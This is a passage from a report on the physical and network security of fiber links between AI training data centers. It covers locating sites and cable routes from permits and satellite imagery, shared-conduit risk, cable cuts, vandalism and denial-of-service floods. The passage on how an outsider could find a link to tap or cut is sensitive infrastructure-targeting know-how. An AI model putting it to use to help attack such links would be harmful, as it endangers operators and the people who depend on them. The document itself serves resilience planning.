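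For everyone else, the answer depends mainly on the link. An operator using dark fiber or a wavelength has little reason not to use optical encryption that covers the filler. If it also worries about intruders in the carrier's switches, it can run a constant-rate tunnel inside the optical layer, provided that sufficiently fast encryptors are available. The tunnel's filler would mostly occupy capacity that would otherwise go unused.

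Padding is harder to justify on a tunnel that crosses a carrier's routers. The filler may cost money, congestion control could cut the speed drastically, and current Linux software doesn't produce a constant rate. The operator would do better to fix the header fields first, which costs almost nothing, and to move the training traffic to a wavelength if the run's timing has to stay secret.

Full padding would also defeat the kind of inspection that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, because traffic counters on a constant-rate tunnel would show the same reading for training, inference and an idle site. Governments enforcing an agreement not to train new models would have to place the counters inside the site, before the traffic reaches the encryptor.

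## Finding data centers and fiber routes from public sources

Someone who wants to tap or cut a training link first has to find it. The data centers at its ends are too large to hide, and companies have to file public documents to build them. The fiber runs underground, and the carriers hold the best records of it. So an outsider can often learn where two sites are and roughly how much power they use, but not which fiber connects them.

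### What builders have to disclose

An American data center typically needs building, water and air-quality permits, and many local governments put these documents online. The air permits are especially informative. Companies need them because backup generators burn diesel, and the permits list the number of generators and the capacity of each. A permit application may also give the address, owner and number of buildings planned. ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, the source list of a data center tracking website, also lists federal facility registries and environmental reviews.

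Permits and announcements can mislead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes two cases in which aerial or satellite images contradicted them. In Memphis, the AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a plane showed 35 by April 2025. In the United Arab Emirates, the builder Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures at a new site were complete. A satellite image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also moved its opening date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

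### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Epoch AI, the research group that estimated the computing equipment at Fairwater Wisconsin, combines these sources in an open database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers pick up leads from announcements, news, social media and older databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for cleared land and for buildings that resemble the company's other sites. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguish a data center from a warehouse.
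2. They follow construction in free, low-resolution images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. They also buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit.
3. They estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, using the number and size of the fans and the specifications of hundreds of products. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so this indicates how much power the computers can draw.
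4. They convert power into a number of chips. If the chip type is unknown, they assume the site has whatever its owner was buying about three months before it opened.

The last two steps use these formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting, and the equipment overhead covers the rest of the servers and the network. A site with 200 megawatts of IT power could run about 115,000 chips if each chip draws one kilowatt and the equipment overhead is 1.74, a value that Epoch uses for some servers.

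Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A year later, Epoch AI's *Data centers* listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, still mostly in the United States. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Sites under 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing.

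### How far off the estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling system's true capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly exact at the two sites where it learned the true cooling capacity. Elsewhere they fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, such as a figure derived from the number of chips. The model is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because the researchers tuned it partly on the same reference data.

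The same group says, more cautiously, that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If its estimate of 369 megawatts for Fairwater Wisconsin is typical, there is about an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between about 264 and 517 megawatts.

Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Fairwater Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It noticed the error because the result was implausible for a building of that size. Standard AWS buildings have no obvious fans on the outside, so the model doesn't work on them. Epoch publishes its corrections. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the power estimate for one Huawei site from 184 to 170 megawatts.

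The Federation of American Scientists report supports the method, but its author had worked on Epoch's project and so isn't independent. The report also cites two skeptics, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about power consumption or the number and type of chips. Epoch's results suggest they were too pessimistic about power, but they were right about chip types, which Epoch usually infers from companies' purchases rather than from the images.

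Satellite images also show construction better than use. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* classes one Huawei building as operational partly because colored motion artifacts on its cooling fans suggest they were turning. Thermal images might show how heavily a site is being used, and a satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of 3.5 meters. Even a perfect power reading would not show who was using the chips. Epoch also says the buildings it groups together as one data center "may or may not be networked together".

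### Why fiber is harder to map

A satellite can photograph an open trench, but little is visible after the crew fills it. According to *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Urban Monitoring* (2026), telecom operators generally don't share their network layouts. The study therefore used operators' websites to check which addresses in Tel Aviv-Jaffa could get fiber service, and assumed that fiber ran along every street. That assumption may be reasonable for home internet connections, but it does not help locate a private line between cities.

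Long routes leave some paperwork because a company needs permission to bury cable along a road or railway. Researchers used public records to build InterTubes, a map of long-distance fiber in the United States. A right-of-way record may show where a company was allowed to dig, but not who leases the fiber today. Carriers also publish maps to attract customers. *Nautilus* (2023), a project that matches internet links to undersea cables, cites Vodafone's. These maps show which cities a carrier serves, but their lines may not follow the cables' actual routes.

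Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, tested whether public data can show that two networks depend on the same physical infrastructure. They used three kinds of data:

- PeeringDB is a database in which networks list the buildings where they connect to others. It shows which operators share a building, but it is self-reported, and a shared building doesn't prove that a particular circuit passes through it.
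- A public atlas of undersea cables shows where they come ashore. Of 11 pairs of cables damaged in the same events in 2024, ten had landing points within 25 kilometers of each other. The atlas draws the routes at sea only schematically.
- Archives of internet routing messages show when networks lose their routes. The researchers expected networks that depended on the same damaged cables to lose routes in the same minute. This happened in none of 12 cases, while randomly shifted data produced a coincidence 44 percent of the time.

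The first two kinds of data can raise a suspicion about a route, but a customer needs the carrier's records to confirm it. The routing test failed completely, at least at one-minute intervals.

Route tracing has similar limits. A tracing program sends packets that prompt each router on the way to reply with its address. *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) explains that this doesn't reveal the physical path and misses routers hidden inside private links and carriers' tunnels. The paper instead infers city-level routes between cloud regions from existing maps. An outsider can't trace a private training link at all, because packets from the internet never enter it.

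Someone who can send packets over a link could use their travel time to narrow down the fiber's possible routes. Sahoo and Acharya calculate that each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 102 kilometers of fiber between the ends, so an 11-millisecond round trip means the fiber is at most about 1,120 kilometers long. But two separate routes can be the same length, and the researchers have not yet tested the method.

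Even the owners of buried lines may not know exactly where the lines are. *Buried Fiber-Optic Geolocalization with Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (Cohen, Nissan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of utility records with ground investigations, in which only 32 percent of the utilities were within two feet of their recorded position and about 21 percent were more than 20 feet away. The comparison covered utilities in general, but fiber is harder than most to locate once buried, because it doesn't conduct electricity and common detectors often miss it. A record that is 20 feet off may still place a cable along the right road, but it can't show whether two cables share a trench.

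### From a route to a strand

Knowing the route still leaves the problem of finding the right fiber. The Fiber Broadband Association's *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 95,000 miles of distinct long-distance routes. On an average mile there are 3.5 carriers with three conduits each, 40 percent of the conduits contain fiber, and each of those holds 400 strands:

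3.5 × 3 × 0.4 × 400 = 1,680 strands

A single strand can also carry many wavelengths, so a customer who leases one wavelength is even harder to find. The association, a trade group that wants more fiber built, acknowledges that exact data isn't available, and an average doesn't show the large differences between routes. The association also reports that large operators now want three or four routes out of each data center, any of which might carry the training traffic. This uncertainty is a serious obstacle to tapping but a much smaller one to cutting, because one cut severs every strand in a cable.

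Companies sometimes disclose that a link exists, as Microsoft did with Fairwater, but not exactly how they use it. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, a trade article written partly with AI, says that pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, typically stays at one site. Microsoft's announcements emphasize jobs that span both sites. An outsider can't tell from public documents which kind of training is running in a given week.

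### What a carrier's records would add

Most of what public sources leave out is in the carrier's files, which intruders such as Salt Typhoon can steal and governments can demand.

| Question | Public sources | Carrier's records and metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the sites? | Usually known for the largest | Add little |
| How much computing power do they have? | Power within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time | Add little |
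| Which carriers serve them? | Often a good guess, from announced contracts and building lists | Confirm the customer |
| Are two sites connected? | Only if a company discloses it | Circuit records name both ends |
| Which route and strand carry the traffic? | Approximate routes at best | Yes, for the carrier's own part of the path |
| Is a training run using the link? | No | Traffic volume and timing, unless the customer hides them |

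The last row does not apply to dark fiber, because the carrier doesn't handle the traffic.

An observer can learn more from public estimates and carrier metadata together than from either alone. In the earlier one-trillion-parameter example, the observer had to guess the batch size to estimate the number of chips. With a public estimate of the number of chips, the observer can calculate the batch size instead. If 36,000 H100-equivalents are all working on the run, the batch size is about 60 million tokens. If the chip estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the batch size ranges from 43 to 84 million tokens.

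### Sean Gorman's map

The argument over whether anyone should compile such information is much older than AI data centers. In July 2003, The Washington Post reported on Sean Gorman, a 29-year-old doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, who had mapped the businesses and industries of the American economy and the fiber network that connected them (Blumenfeld, 2003). He worked with Laurie Schintler, an assistant professor, and Rajendra Kulkarni, a research instructor, using only unclassified material from public sources on the internet. Gorman had wanted to study the internet's effect on economic growth, but turned to security after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

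The map alarmed almost everyone who saw it. Richard Clarke, until recently the White House's head of cyberterrorism policy, said Gorman should hand in the dissertation and get his grade, and that he and his professor "both should burn it" afterward. Brenton Greene of the Department of Homeland Security called the project "a cookbook" for exploiting the country's weaknesses, though he supported it as long as Gorman didn't publish details. At a meeting with technology chiefs from large financial companies, Gorman's team clicked on one cable running into a Manhattan office and brought up the names of 25 telecom providers. The executives suggested that the researchers not be allowed to leave with the laptop.

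The university made the team work in a locked room and decided that Gorman would publish only the most general findings. The Post also agreed, at the university's insistence, not to print the results. The government had few legal means of keeping them secret. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told WNYC Studios that the government can't classify privately compiled information unless it concerns nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, Greene was trying to help the university's center get federal funding. Kathleen Sullivan, then dean of Stanford Law School, told Blumenfeld that the government uses research money to discourage speech it could not constitutionally forbid.

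Gorman completed his doctorate in 2004. Rappaport writes in *On the Map* that Gorman had assured the Department of Homeland Security he could put the more sensitive material in a separate report. In 2006 Gorman and two professors founded a mapping company, FortiusOne, and the department became one of its main clients.

### Whether to publish maps

The bankers' reaction supports both sides of the dispute. They feared what an attacker could do with the map, but the head of their technology group said they were also "amazed" at how interdependent their systems were. The companies that depended on the cables had lacked this information because it was kept secret. After the presentation, the bankers decided to simulate a bombing and a cyberattack in a joint exercise with the telecom industry.

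Michael Vatis, the first director of the government's National Infrastructure Protection Center, acknowledged that publishing a weakness is dangerous until someone fixes it, but doubted that obscurity was "a winning strategy". Not all network engineers favored secrecy either. Donelan (2003), in *Student dissertation or company press releases*, told a mailing list of network operators that he was pleased to see Gorman's work. He pointed out that while some people wanted to keep it secret, government contractors were advertising their emergency communications systems in press releases.

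Operators have good reason to worry about attacks. On April 3, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abu Dhabi. The video cuts from a blurred satellite view to sharp night-vision footage, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google" (The Next Web, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that the Guard had already struck commercial data centers. The video also shows that removing a large building from public maps does little against a state that can find it by other means. Secrecy about sites mainly keeps information from neighbors, researchers and less capable attackers.

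The case for keeping detailed fiber maps private is stronger. Cables are harder to find than buildings, a good map saves an attacker a lot of work, and moving a badly placed cable can take years. But cables are becoming easier to find. Gorman's team had to gather scattered records itself, whereas Epoch AI now often uses AI tools to find and search permit databases. Secrecy also causes problems, because construction crews with poor maps cut cables by accident and customers can't check whether a backup route is really separate.

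To make that check, a company that leases a training link needs each of its carriers to disclose, in confidence, the exact path of the circuits it leases. The company can then compare paths from different carriers, which no carrier can do alone. It doesn't need a public map for this, but Sahoo and Acharya recommend using public data to decide where to demand such evidence before treating two routes as independent.

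## Cable cuts and backup routes that share a conduit

Two routes between a pair of training sites form a shared-risk group if they run through the same pipe, bridge or building. The customer may not find out that they overlap until one accident disables both, because each route has its own carrier, contract and invoice.

### How two carriers end up in one trench

Most of the cost of a long-distance fiber route goes into getting permission to dig and then digging, so a company that opens a trench often lays more pipe than it needs and leases or sells the rest. Other companies can pull cables through those pipes for much less than a new trench would cost. Geography also limits where they can lay cable, because few roads and railways cross a mountain range or a wide river. Some governments encourage sharing through "dig once" policies, under which companies lay their pipes together while a road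 is already dug up.

Circuits from two carriers can therefore meet in several ways:

- The second carrier leases strands in the first carrier's cable.
- It owns a separate cable in the same conduit.
- It has its own conduit, but in the same trench or under the same bridge.
- Its route is miles away for most of the distance but passes through the same exchange building, or enters the data center through the same duct.

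Using two carriers still protects the customer if one of them goes bankrupt or installs faulty router software, but not necessarily against a digger.

### What InterTubes measured

Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015), in *InterTubes*, mapped the long-distance fiber of the continental United States to find out how much of it companies share. They worked in four steps:

1. They started with nine providers whose published maps show exactly where their cables run. This produced 512 conduits.
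2. They checked the positions against public records, such as right-of-way filings, environmental impact statements and lease agreements. These records also showed which companies used the same path.
3. They added 11 providers whose maps show only the cities that each link joins, and provisionally placed each link along the nearest known road or railway.
4. They searched public records again to confirm or correct those positions.

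The finished map has 273 cities, 2,411 links (each belonging to one provider) and 542 conduits. The 11 providers in the third step had nearly as many links as the first nine, but they added only 30 conduits to the map. The other 317 conduits they used were already on it.

| Providers in the conduit | Number of conduits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 542 | 100% |
| At least 2 | 486 | 89.67% |
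| At least 3 | 343 | 63.28% |
| At least 4 | 290 | 53.50% |
| More than 17 of the 20 | 12 | 2.2% |

The study's definitions probably raise these figures a little. A short connection could count as long-distance because two providers shared it, so the map includes some short shared conduits but leaves out similar unshared ones. The researchers also used "conduit" to mean either a pipe or a trench, so two cables counted as sharing a conduit may lie in neighboring pipes, and a digger could hit one and miss the other.

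However, the map left out many companies. The researchers compared it with 4.9 million route traces from early 2014 and identified more tenants from the router names in those traces. One conduit with 18 known providers had at least 13 more.

### Measuring the risk, and reducing it

Durairajan and colleagues built a table with a row for each provider and a column for each conduit. Each cell holds the number of providers that use that conduit, or zero if the provider in that row doesn't use it. They calculated two measures from this table.

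The average number of companies sharing a provider's conduits measures how crowded its routes are. The cable company Suddenlink had the lowest average, while Deutsche Telekom, NTT and XO had some of the highest. The researchers attribute the foreign carriers' high averages to leasing fiber and sharing other companies' trenches, a cheap way to expand into the United States.

The Hamming distance counts the cells in which two providers' rows differ. A small distance means the two depend on mostly the same conduits, so a customer should avoid pairing them as main and backup carriers. This measure also revealed a weakness in Suddenlink's network that the averages had hidden, which is that it had so few alternative paths that it could reach some places only through heavily shared conduits.

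The researchers also used the route traces to roughly estimate how much traffic each conduit carries. Some of the most crowded conduits were also among the busiest.

They then calculated how much sharing the providers could avoid. For the 12 most crowded conduits, a detour through one or two conduits that a provider wasn't already using achieved nearly all the possible reduction in sharing. Repeating this for all 542 conduits brought little further benefit, because many providers were already using the best paths.

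Finally, they modeled building up to ten new conduits, chosen to reduce sharing the most for the least new fiber. Carriers with small American networks, such as Telia and Tata, gained a good deal. Level 3, CenturyLink and Cogent gained very little because they already had many routes, and Suddenlink gained nothing. The researchers suggested that companies could pay for such routes jointly. The companies would share the new conduit from the start, but each would still gain a second path.

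### Wetherall's objection, and what has changed

David Wetherall, a computer scientist at Google and the University of Washington who reviewed the paper, called the map "not convincing as an assessment of risks due to shared physical infrastructure", according to Route Fifty's *Internet map shines a light on capacity and security*. He objected that it shows only the conduits between cities and leaves out wireless and satellite links, so nobody can judge the overall risk without other data.

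He was right about the network as a whole. The number of companies in a conduit shows how many a cut would affect, but not how likely a cut is, how long the repair would take or how much spare capacity there is elsewhere. Durairajan and colleagues acknowledge that their map is highly incomplete, which is partly why they counted the companies in each conduit instead of calculating how many cuts would split the network. They considered such a split very unlikely.

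The objection matters less to a company choosing two circuits, which needs to know whether they share a conduit, not how many other companies use it. Satellites could not replace the fiber. Murphy (2025), in *Redundancy, Resiliency, Repair*, a report for the policy institute CSIS, puts the average satellite's capacity at about 260 Gbit/s, usually divided among thousands of customers. The one-trillion-parameter run in the earlier example uses 3,200 Gbit/s in each direction.

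*Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) later measured conduit lengths and found many significant differences from the original map's published figures, partly because some pairs of cities had several fiber routes between them. The map may therefore understate the choice of routes between those cities.

Mergers have also reduced the number of carriers. The study ranked Level 3 as CenturyLink's best partner, based on the separate routes it could offer. CenturyLink bought Level 3 in 2017, and the combined company is now Lumen. The cables stayed where they were, but a customer who had bought one circuit from each company now has a single supplier, whose engineers can reroute both circuits.

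New cable adds protection against cuts only where it follows a new path. Lumen's contract with Microsoft allows it to pull more cable through conduits that already hold some, which adds capacity but no such protection. InterTubes' percentages are eleven years old, and nobody seems to have published a newer national count.

### How often both routes fail

Suppose each of two routes is down 0.1 percent of the time, or 8.8 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, which is 32 seconds. Now suppose some of each route's downtime comes from events that stop both. If q is the fraction of time that each route is down and s is the share of that downtime with a common cause, then approximately:

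both down = s × q + ((1 − s) × q)²

If s is one tenth, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. Together they come to 53 minutes of outage a year, about 100 times as much as for independent routes.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Time per year with both routes down |
|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds |
| 0.1% | 1 minute |
| 1% | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 53 minutes |
| All of it | 8.8 hours |

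Even if a common cause accounts for only one thousandth of each route's downtime, it doubles the time both routes are down together, compared with independent failures. If a shared bridge causes the whole tenth of downtime that the routes have in common, moving one route off it cuts the 53 minutes to less than half a minute. Halving the downtime of both routes without moving either would still leave 26 minutes.

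A third route that crosses the same bridge doesn't help, because the event that stops the first two also stops it. A fully separate third route would reduce the 53 minutes to about three seconds.

The yearly averages can mislead, because real outages are rare and long. An average of 53 minutes a year means one double failure about every 15 years if every repair takes 13 hours. With independent routes, a double failure would happen about once every 740 years. Even when routes are truly separate, doubling the repair time doubles the downtime of each route and quadruples the time when both are down.

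### The New Jersey cut of September 2026

On September 21, 2026, an air traffic control center in Philadelphia lost both its communications lines. In *Flights disrupted across the US Northeast due to technical problems*, Funk (2026) reports that a circuit on the main line failed in the morning. When the system tried to switch to the backup, workers found that someone had cut the fiber. No commercial flight landed at Newark from about 9:40 a.m. until just after 5:20 p.m. Airlines canceled more than 600 flights there and more than 200 in Philadelphia.

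A railroad construction crew in New Jersey had cut the backup. The transportation secretary blamed Amtrak, which blamed a contractor working for New Jersey Transit. According to Airways Magazine's *FAA Ground Stops Hit Five Northeast Airports After Circuit Failure*, New Jersey Transit said its crew had severed a cable at about 9:45 a.m. The crew was about ten feet from the markings for buried utilities, according to preliminary information, and the agency didn't yet know who had made them. Verizon said it had placed its cable properly.

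The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that repairing the fiber would take 13 hours. Crews worked on both lines. Shortly after 6 p.m., the secretary announced that the lines were working again but did not say which repair had restored service.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the two lines shared a conduit. The main line failed because of an old circuit that was due for replacement, and the backup failed because of a digging accident. Both lines belonged to Verizon, but no published evidence connects the two faults. They appear to be the kind of coincidence that is extremely rare under the 32-second calculation. That calculation is for one site, so an organization with many sites will see such coincidences more often.

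The reported times are too close together to show which line failed first. If a backup fails first and nobody notices, the site is left running on one line. Sending live traffic over both lines at all times avoids this, because the loss of either is then immediately obvious.

### Vandalism of Verizon's lines

On August 9, 2026, vandals cut several of Verizon's fiber cables in Southern California. Customers began reporting problems that morning (Dallow, 2026, *Fiber line vandalism causes Verizon outages across Southern California*), and the company restored service by 7:30 p.m. *Verizon Service Restored After Vandals Cut Fiber Cables* (2026) cites more than 12,000 reports on the website Downdetector, which is not a count of affected customers.

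Verizon has not explained why its backup routes didn't prevent the outage. It mentioned "multiple" cables and "affected sites", which fits a network that can survive one cut but not several. *Access Denied*, by Marder, Zhang and colleagues, describes how carriers often join their buildings in a ring of fiber. After one cut, traffic goes around the ring the other way. A second cut elsewhere isolates every building between the two cuts.

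The August outage may also have had more than one cause. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Vandalized fiber lines cause Verizon service outage for thousands of SoCal customers* (2026) mentions outages in New York and Philadelphia the same day, which the cut cables in California may not explain. Verizon called the incident "network theft and vandalism" but gave no motive. Thieves looking for copper sometimes cut fiber by mistake.

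Marder and colleagues cite more than a dozen such attacks in California between 2009 and 2016, and AT&T twice offered a $250,000 reward for information. Deliberate cuts undermine the joint-failure calculation because someone who wants to stop a link will try to cut both routes. Separate routes still help, since the attacker has to know about both and cut the second before a crew repairs the first.

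### The Nashville bombing

The largest of these failures followed a bombing rather than a fiber cut. On December 25, 2020, a man blew up a motorhome outside an AT&T building in Nashville, Tennessee. The FirstNet Authority, which oversees a national network for emergency services, reports that the communications equipment survived and switched to battery power.

The building then lost its sources of power one after another. The blast cut off grid power and, according to APCO International's *Nashville Christmas Bombing*, damaged three generators beyond repair. WHYY's *Nashville bombing spotlights vulnerable voice, data networks* reports that it also broke two water mains and that crews later pumped more than three feet of water out of the basement. The batteries ran out about six hours after the explosion.

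CISA's *Communications Dependencies Case Study* (2022) explains why repairs took so long. AT&T had staff and equipment on site to restore backup power, but the police had declared the building a crime scene and wouldn't let them in. A fire reignited and forced another evacuation. The outage disrupted about 170 emergency call centers, some in Kentucky and Alabama. AT&T restored commercial service within three days, but the last call centers did not return to normal until January 1.

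AT&T had batteries and generators ready for a power cut. But the generators were close enough together for one event to disable them, so they formed a shared-risk group, like two cables in one conduit. The building was another shared-risk group. The outage affected all the major carriers, so buying service from a second one did not necessarily help. A pair of training sites could have the same weakness if both of their fiber routes pass through one exchange, even if the cables are far apart outside it.

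### Cuts under the sea

Undersea cables matter to a training run only if its sites are on different continents or islands. According to Murphy, anchors from commercial and fishing vessels cause most of the damage to these cables. To repair a cable, a ship has to find the fault, lift the damaged section, splice in a new piece and bury it again. Few ships can do this, and depending on where the break is, the owner may need permits from several governments.

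Some places have far more cuts than others. In CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership*, Geoff Huston of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, counts 27 cuts between 2018 and 2022 to the cables joining Taiwan to its Matsu Islands. That is about one every ten weeks. He counts four more major outages there from 2023 to 2025, and 11 disruptions in the Baltic Sea since 2023, though the Baltic total appears to include power cables and gas pipelines.

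Repair times vary widely. In November 2024, a repair ship fixed a broken cable between Finland and Germany in about ten days. When ships cut both cables to the Matsu Islands within a week in February 2023, the islands waited about 50 days for a repair. A second cable gives little protection when the first stays broken for weeks in water where ships often drag their anchors.

Investigators have seldom proved intent. Officials suspect Russia in several Baltic cases and China in several near Taiwan, but a captain can claim that the anchor slipped. In June 2025, a Taiwanese court sentenced a Chinese captain to three years in prison for deliberately damaging a cable. That October, a Helsinki court dismissed charges against the officers of a tanker suspected of breaking several Baltic cables with its anchor. The court ruled that it lacked jurisdiction and did not decide whether they had acted on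 purpose. In early 2024, a ship hit by missiles in the Red Sea dropped its anchor, which damaged several cables. Murphy treats that damage as an indirect result of the attack, not as sabotage.

### Checking that routes stay separate

Engineers give a number to each item whose failure could stop several links at once, such as a conduit, a bridge or a building. Each link then has a list of the numbered items it depends on. Suppose one link's list is 12, 40 and 77, and another's is 15, 40 and 81. Both depend on item 40, which might be a bridge, so they belong to the same shared-risk group. Routing software can compare the lists and choose a backup that shares no number with the main link.

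This works well within one carrier's network if its records are accurate. It often fails between carriers because each uses its own numbers and may not know whose cables lie beside its own. The customer then has to compare the carriers' maps itself.

The customer also has to decide how far apart two routes must be to count as separate. A single digger won't cut pipes on opposite sides of a road, but a landslide could. If the rule is too strict, no affordable pair of routes will satisfy it. A sensible rule might require several miles between the routes wherever possible and list every exception, such as the last stretch into the data center, so that the customer can decide whether to pay for another entrance.

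A route map is of little use unless the contract commits the carrier to it. A useful contract attaches the route, sets a minimum distance from the other circuit, requires notice before the carrier changes the route, and lets the customer inspect the records. Penalties are a weaker safeguard because a refund of the monthly fee covers little of the cost of a stalled training run.

Routes that start out separate may later share a path, because carriers move circuits to free up capacity, retire old equipment or get around a fault, and a temporary detour can become permanent. Donelan (2015), in *Academic Paper*, another message to a network operators' mailing list, recalls a study by ATIS, an American telecom standards group that had access to carriers' private maps and sent people to check on the ground. He summarises the result as "Circuit route diversity sucks" and adds that the procedures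 for keeping circuits separate were even worse. This is one engineer's recollection of an old report, but ATIS had better evidence than the public records used for InterTubes.

The customer therefore needs to repeat the check on a schedule and after every major repair. Between checks, the customer should also ask for a new map if the round-trip time between its encryptors changes suddenly and stays changed.

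Many operators test a backup by switching off the main route. This shows that the equipment works and that the backup can carry the load, but not that the two routes are physically separate, because two cables in the same conduit would also pass.

### What owning the fiber changes

If a company owns its fiber, or leases dark fiber for decades, no carrier can move its traffic onto another path unannounced to save capacity. The company can insist on knowing where each strand runs before signing, and it can choose a longer second route that a carrier would find unprofitable. It can also monitor the fiber directly, which helps it detect taps as well.

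Owning a cable doesn't make it harder to cut. If it runs through another company's conduit, that company may control the repair and decide whose cable its crew splices first. If a state widens the road along the trench, every company with cable there may have to move it, perhaps onto the same temporary path.

A company that can afford to dig its own trench avoids sharing a conduit, but it still has to follow roads or railways and cross rivers at existing crossings, so its conduit may hang from the same bridge as the carriers' cables. It also needs its own repair crews, or a contract that gives it priority with another company's crews, and a large cable can take many hours to splice.

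A company linking two training sites may do best to own the main route and lease a backup from a carrier whose path stays well away from it. The company then knows the main route exactly and has to audit only the backup. It also avoids relying on a single organization for both routes, which the Philadelphia control center did.

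## Denial of service and deliberate degradation

A link can fail or slow down even when every fiber on the route is intact. In the usual denial-of-service attack, junk traffic overloads the line or the routers along it. Someone who controls equipment on the route can also discard or delay packets. When two sites train a model synchronously, even a partial slowdown of the link between them delays both.

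### What each type of link avoids

Anyone on the internet can send junk to a tunnel whose encryptor has a public address. The encryptor rejects each junk packet because its check value is wrong, but this doesn't help once junk has filled the line leading to the encryptor. A tunnel with a private address can still be disrupted by attacks on other targets if those attacks congest routers it shares. Someone who controls equipment on the path, as Salt Typhoon did at several carriers, can single out one customer's packets.

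| Link | Flood aimed at its address | Congestion from attacks on others | Interference from equipment on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel over the public internet | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed in every network on the way |
| Tunnel across one carrier's routers | Avoids it if the address is private and the carrier blocks outside traffic | Exposed if the same routers carry internet traffic | Exposed in the carrier's routers |
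| Wavelength service | Avoids it | Avoids it | An intruder can switch the wavelength off or send it a longer way |
| Dark fiber | Avoids it | Avoids it | Only in the customer's own equipment, or by reaching the fiber |

The carrier's optical switches pass each wavelength through as one continuous signal, so an intruder in a switch normally can't pick out individual packets. A flood that disabled the carrier's management system would leave existing wavelengths running, although the carrier might be unable to reroute one until the flood ended. Some "private lines" run over the same routers as the carrier's internet traffic, so buyers need to check which kind they are getting.

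### The size of recent floods

The largest floods come from botnets, networks of hijacked devices such as home routers and security cameras. The record attack in Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* reached 31.4 terabits per second (Tbit/s), almost ten times the capacity of the link in the one-trillion-parameter example. *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* (Paganini, 2026) attributes it to the Aisuru/Kimwolf botnet and reports that it lasted 35 seconds.

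Cloudflare (2026), which sells protection against such attacks, stopped 130 floods above 1 Tbit/s in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second. It counted 251 in the third. The company suggests that the fall may reflect police action against four large botnets, including Aisuru, early in the year. The timing fits poorly, since the number first rose sixfold. The counts cover only attacks on Cloudflare's own network, so they are better evidence of how large floods can get than of how many there are.

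Most floods are far smaller. In the third quarter, 98 percent stayed below 1 Gbit/s and 96 percent ended within ten minutes, though one from a botnet in the same family as Aisuru lasted almost 50 hours. A 1 Gbit/s flood would take up 0.25 percent of a 400 Gbit/s port. It would do no harm while the sites were computing, but during a gradient exchange the port is already full, so some traffic would be delayed or dropped.

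*Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) found that attack traffic against a sample of generative AI services rose by as much as 347 percent in one month. Those attacks hit public websites, which a private training link doesn't depend on.

### Aisuru's effect on carriers that were not targets

Aisuru's operators mostly attacked companies that host online games, but the traffic had to cross other networks first. *ASERT Threat Summary* (Dobbins, 2025) reports that infected devices in customers' homes sent out more than 1.5 Tbit/s at once, significantly disrupting several broadband carriers. Some attacks exceeded four billion packets per second and overwhelmed line cards, the parts of a large router that hold its ports, which disrupted bystanders' traffic. A failed card cuts off every customer connected to it, including those who use a private tunnel and never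 touch the internet.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes a case that outsiders could partly check. TCPShield, which protects Minecraft servers, received more than 15 Tbit/s of attack traffic on October 8, 2025. Its network supplier, OVH, then dropped it as a customer. An engineer at the company that took over its protection said the attacks had congested OVH's external ports in Miami for several weeks, as OVH's public traffic map showed. In the engineer's logs, 11 of the 20 largest sources of the October 8 attack were American internet providers, and AT&T's customers sent much more traffic than any other provider's. Comcast, also on the list, said its network was coping with no impact.

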